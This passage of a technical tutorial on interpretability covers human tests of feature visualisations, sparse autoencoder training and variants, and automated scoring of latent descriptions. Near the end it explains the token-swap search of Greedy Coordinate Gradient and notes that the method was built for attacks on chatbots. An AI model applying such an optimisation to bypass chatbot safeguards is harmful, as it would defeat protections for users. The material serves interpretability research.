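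*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tested that ability. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered a square in each. They put one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered the activation least. Participants looked at reference images for the channel and chose the copy they thought would activate it more.

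Participants were right about 67% of the time with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with photographs or other kinds of reference image, and 60% with no reference images. The simple strategy of choosing the copy whose main object is still visible was right 63% of the time. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the other participants.

So synthetic images had no measurable advantage at what they are meant to do. However, the task may not be very sensitive. One set of reference photographs was blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, which nearly shows the answer, and even this didn't help. A fixed-size square can also cover too much or too little of the relevant part.

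Both experiments used the 2017 recipe on InceptionV1. Görgün and colleagues report that participants in their own user study found VITAL's images easier to understand than those of older methods. That is encouraging, but an easily understood image can still misrepresent the unit.

### Larger and newer models

Bigger networks might be easier to interpret, because a network with more units has less need to store several features in one unit, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with the task of choosing between two photographs, collecting more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images.

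Neither kind of scale improved people's scores. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for every model, and slightly lower for the newer designs than for InceptionV1. They scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images for every model tested with both. The researchers made no synthetic images for vision transformers because they found no generally accepted way to do so. Scores with synthetic images were highest for InceptionV1 and a network trained to resist adversarial examples, but photographs were still much more helpful for both.

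The most worrying result came from a harder version of the task. The researchers replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations and similarly less extreme ones from the other end. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic. The researchers tested only two models this way, but the result fits the concern raised by the theorem, since knowing what activates a unit most told people little about how it responds to slightly less extreme images.

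The comparison between models is less reliable. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's activation range. These carry almost no information about the unit, so participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, apparently by elimination. For example, if the weakly activating references include corn and one of the two test photographs shows corn, the other is probably the answer.

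This reverses the ranking of those two models. ResNet50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer is about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet50 only 23. Even so, when Borowski and colleagues showed people a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, people scored higher with photographs (73%) than with synthetic images (about 65%).

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks with no second photograph to rule out. They used six vision transformers: two supervised models trained on labelled images, DINOv2 and DINOv3, trained on images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP, trained on images paired with text. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's final representation and tested its latents instead of neurons. To find comparable latents, they used the same 559 photographs for every model and chose the three latents that contributed most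 to classifying each photograph.

Participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps showing where the latent fired in them. In the localizability task, they clicked where they expected the latent to fire in a new photograph. In the semanticity task, they described the latent in their own words and rated their confidence. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

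The localizability score depends on how the clicked spot ranks among all the spots in that photograph's heatmap. A click on a spot of average activation scores 50, and a click on the highest spot scores 100. If the average falls at the 70th percentile, a click at the 85th percentile is halfway from there to the top, so it scores 75. Random clicks would average about 40 in this example, and even less for a latent that fires in a smaller area, so "chance" is a slightly loose name for a score of 50.

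The table gives the median scores. Plausibility measures how well a description matches the photographs, as scored by a separate image-and-text model. Its chance level is 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same latent were.

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S (smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
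| Supervised ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four newer models scored below the supervised model of the same size on localizability, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2, even though it came last on localizability and agreement, so a person's confidence is poor evidence that they understand a feature.

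Better performance at classifying or segmenting images wasn't associated with higher interpretability, although with six models only a very strong relationship would be detectable. Models whose latents fired in small, well-defined areas were more interpretable, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between localizability and interpretability. Models that group objects into broad categories much as people do also tended to be more interpretable. These two properties may occur together, so six models can't show which one matters.

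The size of the gap depends partly on how Colin and colleagues made the heatmaps. When they rescored the same clicks with a different heatmap method, ViT-B fell to 73.8, DINOv3 to 72.4 and CLIP to 72.2, while the smaller supervised model dropped below DINOv3 and CLIP to 69.2. ViT-B still came first, but by only 1.4 points. Choosing latents by their contribution to ImageNet classes may also favour models trained on labels. Retraining the autoencoders from a different random start mattered less, since no model's score moved by more than 3.3 points when the researchers counted only the latents that reappeared.

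We can't tell from this study how much the synthetic images helped, because every participant saw them together with photographs and heatmaps. A participant could have ignored the MACO image and still done well. Measuring its effect would require a second group who saw everything except that image. The 2021 study by Zimmermann and colleagues came closest to this comparison for the older method. Some of its participants saw five photographs and four synthetic images, and they did about as well as those who saw only photographs.

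### A short checking procedure

Suppose the images for a unit suggest that it responds to dog fur. A researcher can test this in five steps:

1. Write down the description and what it predicts before looking at more data. A response to fur predicts a high activation for a fur rug and a low one for a hairless dog.
2. Run the layer-by-layer comparison, using the unit's top-activating photographs in place of a class and random photographs as the baseline. If the visualisation resembles the top photographs no more than random ones do in the middle layers, give it little weight.
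3. Predict the unit's activation on new photographs from its whole range, including moderate activations. It is best to ask someone who hasn't seen the answers, and to give a second person uninformative reference images to find out how far guessing gets them.
4. Cover or edit the fur in some photographs and an equally large area in others, then measure the change in activation. Compare the description's predictions with a simple rule, such as expecting the biggest drop when the main object disappears.
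5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a description based on photographs alone. If it predicts just as well, the synthetic image has added nothing for this unit.

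## Training a sparse autoencoder

Polysemantic neurons and single positions in the residual stream are often bad units to visualise, and even a clear visualisation of a bad unit is of little use. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the hope that their latents will be better units.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE is a small network with a single hidden layer. Researchers train it on activations recorded from a finished network, whose own weights stay fixed. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one activation for each latent:

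z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the latents:

x̂ = Dz + b

Here z is the list of latent activations and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each row of E holds the weights that one latent applies to x, and c holds one bias per latent. Each column of D is one latent's direction, and the columns form the dictionary, which usually has many more directions than x has numbers. The list b starts out as a typical activation. The encoder subtracts b and the decoder adds it back, so the latents only need to represent how x differs from what is typical.

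Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise this loss, averaged over the recorded activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term, the squared error, is the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild x almost perfectly by using hundreds of latents at a time, and those latents wouldn't need to be interpretable. Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, known as L0, but this count changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. They use the L1 penalty as a substitute because it does have a useful gradient.

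The penalty can also be reduced without making the activations sparser. Halving every latent activation and doubling every direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, prevented this by keeping every direction at length 1. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction.

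### A forward pass by hand

Take a dictionary with three directions in a plane, the same arrangement that stored features A, B and C in the earlier example of superposition:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866), (−0.5, −0.866)

The arithmetic is shorter if both biases are zero and the encoder uses the same weights as the decoder. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) start training with the encoder and decoder weights parallel, then let them diverge.

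Suppose the activation is x = (2.1, 0.1). The encoder takes its dot product with each direction, which gives the pre-activations:

- first latent: 1 × 2.1 + 0 × 0.1 = 2.1
- second latent: −0.5 × 2.1 + 0.866 × 0.1 = −0.963
- third latent: −0.5 × 2.1 − 0.866 × 0.1 = −1.137

Keeping only the largest value gives z = (2.1, 0, 0), and the decoder outputs 2.1 × (1, 0) = (2.1, 0). The difference from x is (0, 0.1), so the squared error is 0.01. The SAE represents the activation as "feature A at strength 2.1". We can't tell from this result whether the missing 0.1 is noise or a trace of a feature that isn't in the dictionary.

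Adding an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 makes the loss (2.1 − z)² + 0.01 + 0.1z, where z is the activation of the first latent. Its slope is −2(2.1 − z) + 0.1, which is zero at z = 2.05. The loss there is 0.2175, compared with 0.22 at 2.1, so training lowers the activation to 2.05 even though this makes the reconstruction worse. This effect is called shrinkage. In this example the reduction is 0.05 whatever the strength of the feature, which hardly matters at 2.1, but a latent that should have an activation of 0.1 loses half of it, and one that should have 0.04 stays at zero.

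Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage in SAEs on GPT-2 small. They kept the set of active latents fixed and solved for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. For SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, these activations were higher on average than the encoder's.

### Variants and the faults they repair

Besides causing shrinkage, the L1 penalty doesn't let a researcher choose the number of active latents directly. The researcher has to train several SAEs with different values of λ to find one that gives roughly the right number. Gao and colleagues addressed both problems with TopK, which keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, as in the worked example with k = 1. The loss is then just the squared error. In their test, TopK SAEs showed no systematic shrinkage and reconstructed activations more accurately than L1 SAEs with the same number of active latents. Correcting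 the shrinkage in the L1 SAEs closed only part of this gap, so L1 training must also have led to a worse choice of latents or directions.

One fault of TopK is that it gives every token exactly k latents, whether the token is a comma or a technical term. The SAE also becomes tuned to its k. When Gao and colleagues allowed a trained SAE slightly more than k latents, its reconstructions improved a little, but with many more they became much worse. Adding a second loss term, computed with 4k latents and weighted by 1/8, fixed this but made reconstructions with k latents slightly less accurate.

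BatchTopK lets the number vary by applying the limit to a whole batch of tokens. Suppose k = 2 and a batch has three tokens, with these positive pre-activations:

| Token | Pre-activations | Kept by TopK | Kept by BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3, 2 |
| 2 | 6, 1 | 6, 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.5 |

Both methods keep six values, but TopK discards a 3 and keeps a 0.5. With BatchTopK, a token's latents depend on the other tokens in the batch, which would be awkward in use. After training, researchers therefore replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold estimated from the training batches.

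JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold θ for each latent. The latent's activation is its pre-activation if that is above θ, and zero otherwise. With θ = 0.5, a pre-activation of 0.4 becomes 0 and one of 2.1 stays at 2.1. An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −0.5 would also remove the 0.4, but it would reduce the 2.1 to 1.6. A small change in θ usually leaves the output unchanged, so the threshold has no useful gradient and training has to use an approximation. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) used JumpReLU for Google DeepMind's first large set of open SAEs. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that training for the successor added a quadratic penalty on L0 and a penalty on latents that activate too often.

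All these methods still reward the SAE for using few latents, which can damage general features. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about a dog activates both at strength 1. Two separate latents reconstruct this exactly, with an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent that points halfway between them also reconstructs it exactly, but its activation, and therefore its penalty, is only 1.41. The SAE therefore tends to learn a merged "dog" latent and an "animal" latent that is active for every animal except dogs, a problem called feature absorption.

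Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by using a loss that adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries, for example the first 1,000 latents, the first 8,000 and the full set. If "animal" is among the first 1,000 and "dog" isn't, the smallest dictionary can reconstruct a text about dogs properly only if "animal" is active. Gemma Scope 2 uses a version of this loss. *A bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* uses smaller inner dictionaries than the original work to make the most frequent features easier to study.

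### Where to train and on what data

Templeton and colleagues trained on the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to hold the most abstract features. They also hoped to avoid the problem of features spread over several MLP layers, since the stream collects their outputs. Gao and colleagues chose a point five sixths of the way through GPT-4, late enough to include many features but before the model specialises in predicting the next token. These reasons are sensible, but neither group tested them with a detailed comparison of latents from different layers. Developers of recent open collections avoid the choice by training SAEs at every layer.

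An SAE can only learn features that appear in its training data. Bricken and colleagues found that more data made latents look sharper and easier to interpret, and settled on 8 billion activations for a tiny model. The length and source of the texts also matter. Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens and acknowledge that these may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) trained SAEs on five sets of texts, using two models that turn a text into a single vector. Any two of these SAEs had between 26% and 59% of their features in common. An SAE trained on the chat version of a model, with conversations in the data, is therefore a better choice for studying how a chatbot refuses requests.

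Activations also need some preparation, because a few are much longer than the rest. An activation 100 times as long as the others contributes 10,000 times as much squared error for the same proportional mistake, so it can dominate training. The Qwen Team removed such outliers when training the SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), and found that they occurred most often at the first token of a text. Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation to length 1 instead.

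### How many latents, and how many active

A larger dictionary reconstructs activations more accurately and includes rarer features, but it may split one general latent into several specific ones. Peng and colleagues think researchers have worried too much about this splitting. About 70% of the features in their SAEs with 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 latents. Some general features disappeared at intermediate sizes and came back at larger ones. Their results come from embedding models, so latents in a chatbot may behave differently.

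Larger dictionaries also need more data. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training on GPT-4 activations grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Ten times as many latents therefore need about 4.5 times as many tokens. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of tokens, so it rises about 45-fold. The highest learning rate that works also falls as the dictionary grows, in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of latents halves it.

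Choosing how sparse to make the SAE involves a harder compromise. When Gao and colleagues raised k on GPT-2 small, simple patterns of words explained the latents less well. But individual latents became better at identifying known properties such as sentiment, and removing one affected fewer output tokens. These gains reversed at k = 512, which is close to the 768 dimensions of the model's residual stream. At that point many latents were active much of the time, so the SAE was hardly sparse.

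A high k can also make latents unreliable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. For rare latents in GPT-2, the rate fell from 64.5% at k = 32 to 49.7% at k = 128, while the number of latents made little difference. Reconstructions improved over the same range, so choosing the SAE with the lowest error would have meant choosing the least stable one. Huang and colleagues found that rare latents often rank only just inside the top k, so a slight rewording can push them out. Some latents should stop being active, however, such as one that represents a particular word that the paraphrase replaces. These SAEs were also trained on at most 10 million tokens, thousands of times fewer than the large SAEs below, so the size of the effect may be different in those.

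Most people can start with an SAE that someone else has trained. In its notes for *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a set of SAEs for a chat model, Google generally recommends a width of about 64,000 or 256,000 latents, with 30 to 60 active at a time.

### Reviving dead latents

In a large dictionary, many latents stop activating early in training. A latent that never activates doesn't affect the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient and can't recover on its own. Researchers usually count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. Dead latents waste computing power and make the SAE's working dictionary smaller than its nominal size.

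Bricken and colleagues revived them by resampling. They checked periodically for latents that hadn't activated for many steps, and reset those latents' encoder weights to match activations that the SAE was rebuilding badly. Gao and colleagues used an extra loss term called AuxK, which works in three steps:

1. Compute the error left by the normal reconstruction, e = x − x̂.
2. Take the dead latents with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and use them alone to rebuild e.
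3. Add the squared error of this second reconstruction to the main loss, with a weight of 1/32.

In the worked example, e was (0, 0.1). Suppose the dictionary also had a dead latent with direction (0, 1). Its pre-activation on x is 0.1, below the first latent's 2.1, so it is not selected, but it reconstructs e exactly. AuxK gives dead latents a gradient towards directions like this, which the active latents don't capture, until they start to enter the top k. It adds about 10% to the compute used in training.

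Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. When they added the AuxK loss and initialised the encoder weights parallel to the decoder directions, only 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million. *Qwen-Scope* also uses AuxK and reports almost no dead latents in nearly all of its SAEs.

### Sparse autoencoders for vision models

The same procedure works on vision transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2, whose latents were used in the experiments on human understanding described earlier. The main difference is the choice between training on patch tokens and training on the CLS token. A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches gives 196 patch tokens but only one CLS token, so training on patches provides far more data from the same images. Researchers can also mark where on the image a patch latent is active, whereas a CLS latent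 describes the image as a whole and has no location.

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, used CLS tokens to follow features during training. They trained a separate BatchTopK SAE for each layer at each of many checkpoints, then matched latents that ranked the same images in a similar order. They also applied each SAE to the other layers and checkpoints, because separately trained SAEs can miss a feature or divide it differently. Features tended to move between layers early in training, more often towards earlier layers than later ones, and the deeper layers settled first. A researcher could not have found this with a probe, which needs labels for each feature in advance.

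Two SAEs trained on identical activations from different random starting points can learn different dictionaries. Archetypal SAEs, developed for vision models, make this less likely by requiring each dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. If the only activations were (2, 0) and (0, 2), the SAE could use (1, 1) but not (−1, 1). This restriction prevents latents from pointing in directions the data doesn't support. It could also exclude a genuine feature that only appears mixed with others, so a relaxed version allows small departures from the average.

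### From one layer to whole families of models

Bricken and colleagues developed SAEs for language models in 2023, at around the same time as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2024). Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents for a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely.

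One of the researchers compared the autoencoder's latents with neurons by scoring 412 samples of activating text, without knowing which kind of unit each came from. The samples covered the whole range of each unit's activations, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning if the rater sees only its strongest examples. The score combined confidence in the explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the tokens that the unit made more likely. The median neuron scored 0, which means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median sample from a latent scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. A single rater from the team is weak evidence, but an automated test gave a similar result. The language model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit and used it to pick out tokens that the unit promoted.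 It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues tested whether the method would work on a much larger model by applying it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, with SAEs of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many latents responded to the same idea in several languages, and some responded to pictures even though the SAEs were trained only on text. One of these, for the Golden Gate Bridge, later became the best-known SAE latent. But 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, compared with 2% in the smallest, which left the largest with only about 12 million working latents.

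Gao and colleagues followed a month later with their 16-million-latent SAE, which they trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. They also fitted a formula for the error of a fully trained SAE with n latents, k of them active:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Always guessing the average activation would give an error of 1. With k = 32, the formula gives about 0.36 for 1 million latents and 0.30 for 16 million. The second term doesn't depend on n, so even an unlimited dictionary would leave an error of 0.20. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain noise, or structure other than sparse directions. Raising k to 128 with only 1 million latents gives about 0.28, a bigger improvement than multiplying the dictionary by 16. But for the reasons above, a lower error doesn't guarantee more useful latents. Larger models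 also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and many of the GPT-4 latents still responded to unrelated things when the researchers looked at random examples.

Since then, developers of open SAEs have mostly covered more models and layers instead of making dictionaries larger. Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents between them, according to VentureBeat's *DeepMind's Gemma Scope peers under the hood of large language models*. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every size of Gemma 3 and also includes transcoders, which reproduce a layer's computation instead of its activations. Making it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion weights in total, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). *Qwen-Scope* followed in May 2026 with 544 SAEs for seven models, counting each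 layer and setting separately.

| Source | Model | Where the SAEs were trained | Latents per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | MLP | 512 to 131,072 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | 1 million to 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Residual stream, five sixths of the way through | Up to 16 million |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 (2B and 9B, parts of 27B) | Every layer and its parts | Up to 1 million |
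| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 (270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B) | Every layer and its parts | Up to 1 million |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 (1.7B to 35B) | Residual stream, every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 |

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are still the largest in the table, although both date from 2024. Researchers can use the newer collections to follow a feature from layer to layer, which they can't do with a single SAE in the middle of a model, however large it is.

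## Finding what activates a language model feature

Training a sparse autoencoder on a language model produces thousands or millions of latents, but it doesn't show what they respond to. Researchers usually find out by collecting top-activating examples, as they do for vision units, but here the examples are passages from a large collection of text, called a corpus.

A latent that seems dead may activate on longer passages or different text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B in passages of 256 tokens. In SAEs with 131,000 latents, an average of 15% of the latents in each layer never activated. This fell to 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs, and to 1% with short passages from a corpus closer to the SAEs' training data.

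### What the top passages hide

*Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) describes a neuron in the open model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Almost every text that raises its activation above 5 contains such a phrase, but many unrelated texts produce activations up to 5. Someone who read only the top passages would call it the "example" neuron and miss the unrelated texts that also activate it.

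The remedy is to sort all the activating passages by activation, divide them into ten equal groups (deciles), and read some passages from each. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent whose top passages were all about buffers, things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range showed that it also responded to "buff" and to the television character Buffy. The description based on the whole range was correct for 93% of test passages, compared with 74% for the one based on the top passages.

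For another latent, the top passages gave the better description. They were clearly about food and leftovers, and the description based on them scored 89%. Passages from the whole range led to a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 54%, barely better than guessing. Sampling from the whole range works better on average, but it is worth writing both descriptions and testing them on the same passages.

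### Written descriptions and simulated activations

Nobody has time to read passages for a million latents, so researchers use a language model to write the descriptions. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did this for all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) sets out their recipe, which has three steps:

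1. GPT-4 receives the neuron's five top-activating passages, each 64 tokens long, with the activation at each token converted to a whole number from 0 to 10. It writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some new passages, and predicts the activation at each token on the same scale. This step is called simulation.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted activations, p, and the true ones, a.

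score = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

Here i runs over the tokens, and p̄ and ā are the averages. Suppose the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 0 and 8. The prediction 0, 0, 0, 4 scores a perfect 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. The prediction 0, 4, 0, 4, with one false alarm, scores 0.58.

Most neurons scored badly, and the average was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). Just over 1,000 neurons scored 0.8 or more, but OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* that most of these weren't very interesting. The low scores may be partly due to using single neurons as the unit of analysis. In their class notes *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Atkinson and Feucht report that neurons in one layer averaged 0.147, while directions that Bills and colleagues had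 adjusted to raise the score averaged 0.718.

Correlation also doesn't show whether the description captures the part of the activation that the model uses. Bills and colleagues therefore proposed a second score, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model runs:

ablation score = 1 − (output change with simulated activations) / (output change with the neuron's average activation)

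If the simulated activations change the model's predictions by 0.02 and the average changes them by 0.10, the score is 0.8. This score takes a lot of computation, so they mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

Even a high correlation can be misleading. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and treated each description as a prediction about when the neuron activates. They measured:

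precision = matching texts that activate the neuron / all matching texts

recall = matching texts that activate the neuron / all texts that activate the neuron

A text matches if it fits the description. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. The neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Within this group, the original score had almost no correlation (−0.1) with a combined measure of precision and recall. Huang and colleagues also swapped neurons' activations between inputs and found no evidence that the neurons carried the described concepts to the model's output.

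The problem comes from scoring descriptions on five top-activating passages and five random ones. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages contains it is about 0.5%, so the description will almost always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

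### Detecting which passages activate a latent

Paulo and colleagues ask the scoring model an easier question. In detection, it reads the description and a passage and answers whether the latent is active anywhere in the passage. They test each latent on 100 activating passages, ten from each decile, and 100 passages on which it is inactive. The score is the share of correct answers:

detection score = (correct "active" + correct "inactive") / all passages

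A smaller example uses ten activating passages, one from each decile, and ten inactive ones. The scoring model correctly labels the activating passages from the top seven deciles, but mislabels the bottom three and one of the inactive passages. The score is (7 + 9) / 20 = 0.80, where guessing would give 0.50. If all ten activating passages had come from the top decile and the model had labelled them all correctly, the same description would have scored (10 + 9) / 20 = 0.95.

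Using equal numbers of active and inactive passages also understates how serious false alarms are. Suppose this latent is active in one passage in a thousand. Among 100,000 passages, the description would pick out 70 of the 100 active ones and about 9,990 inactive ones, so fewer than 1% of the passages it selected would activate the latent. Random inactive passages are also easy to reject, because they rarely have anything in common with the active ones. Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages that activate similar latents instead, which would be a harder and more useful test.

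Fuzzing works like detection but marks particular words in each passage, and the scoring model judges whether the marks are correct. The two methods catch different mistakes. One description, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The scoring model could recognise the right words once they were marked, but it couldn't identify which passages would activate the latent. The table compares the cost of computing each score with Llama 3.1 70B and how well each score agreed with people's ratings of 81 descriptions.

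| Score | What the scoring model must decide | Cost for 100,000 latents | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How active the latent is at each token | $3,600 or more | 0.60 |
| Detection | Whether the passage activates it | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked words activate it | $676 | 0.69 |

Scoring a latent's description costs far more than writing it. Paulo and colleagues estimate that describing a million latents costs $200, while scoring the descriptions by detection costs nearly $6,000. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), a smaller project on Llama 3.2 1B, reports spending $5 to describe 540 latents and $45 to score the descriptions.

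A typical latent in these tests scored about 0.75 on both detection and fuzzing. Random descriptions scored 0.51, and descriptions of latents in an untrained SAE about 0.55. A low score doesn't always mean that a latent is meaningless. One latent with a detection score of 0.6 has a simple effect, making the model write words related to reputation, but no simple property of the input explains when it activates.

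Scores for individual latents are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same latents in two models after changing the corpus, the random draw of passages, the model that wrote the descriptions, or the wording of the descriptions. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents. With a new draw of passages, this share was only 18% and 7% for detection in the two models, and about zero for simulation. The ten best latents from two different draws overlapped about as much as chance would predict. Fuzzing scores were slightly more stable across draws, but fuzzing was the only one of the three scoring methods whose results changed much when the descriptions were reworded.

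Some of this noise may arise because the corpora were small (10,000 passages of 32 tokens), which gave rare latents few chances to activate. Average scores were much steadier, with detection between 0.655 and 0.688 on four very different corpora. These scores are therefore safer for describing a whole SAE than for choosing individual latents, unless several draws lead to the same choice.

### Scoring latents without descriptions

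A low score for a latent's description can mean that the latent is hard to understand or that the description is bad. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by leaving out the description. In its intruder test, a person or language model sees five passages, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

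The two researchers also took the test on 105 latents from a small language model, and were right 64% of the time overall and 78% on the highest deciles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. In a variant, all five passages activated the latent, but one came from a different decile. When four came from the top decile and one from the bottom, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. Passages that activate a latent strongly therefore often look different from those that activate it weakly, which is another reason to read both.

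A cheaper version needs only a small embedding model, which turns each passage into a vector. For a new activating passage q, the program calculates:

Δ = average similarity of q to activating passages − average similarity of q to inactive passages

If the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, Δ is 0.2, so q is closer to the passages it belongs with. The program makes the same comparison for inactive passages, and the latent's score reflects how well these differences separate active passages from inactive ones. These scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human intruder scores when Paulo and Belrose trained the embedding model for the task, and 0.42 without that training. A researcher who wants to use the latent still needs a description of what it means, because neither test provides one.

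### Why tokens block gradient ascent

All these methods depend on what is in the corpus. Activation maximisation avoids this for images by adjusting pixel values gradually, but tokens are discrete, so text can't be adjusted in the same way. One can instead run gradient ascent on token embeddings, but the resulting vectors usually don't match any real token, and replacing them with the nearest token embeddings can lose most of the activation.

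A better approach uses the gradient only to suggest which tokens to try. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per vocabulary token, with a 1 for the token itself and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's embedding. This step is differentiable, so one backward pass gives a gradient value for every vocabulary token at every position in the prompt. The difference between two tokens' values at a position estimates how much swapping one for the other there would change the activation.

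Suppose embeddings have two numbers, and the gradient at one position is (2, −1). If "cat" has the embedding (1, 0), its dot product with the gradient is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2. If "fur" has the embedding (2, 1), its dot product is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. Replacing "cat" with "fur" should therefore raise the activation by about 1. This is only an estimate, because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and a swap is a large change. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues developed in 2023 for attacks on chatbots, randomly picks some of the swaps with high estimates, runs the model on each, and keeps the best.

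### Trading activation against fluency

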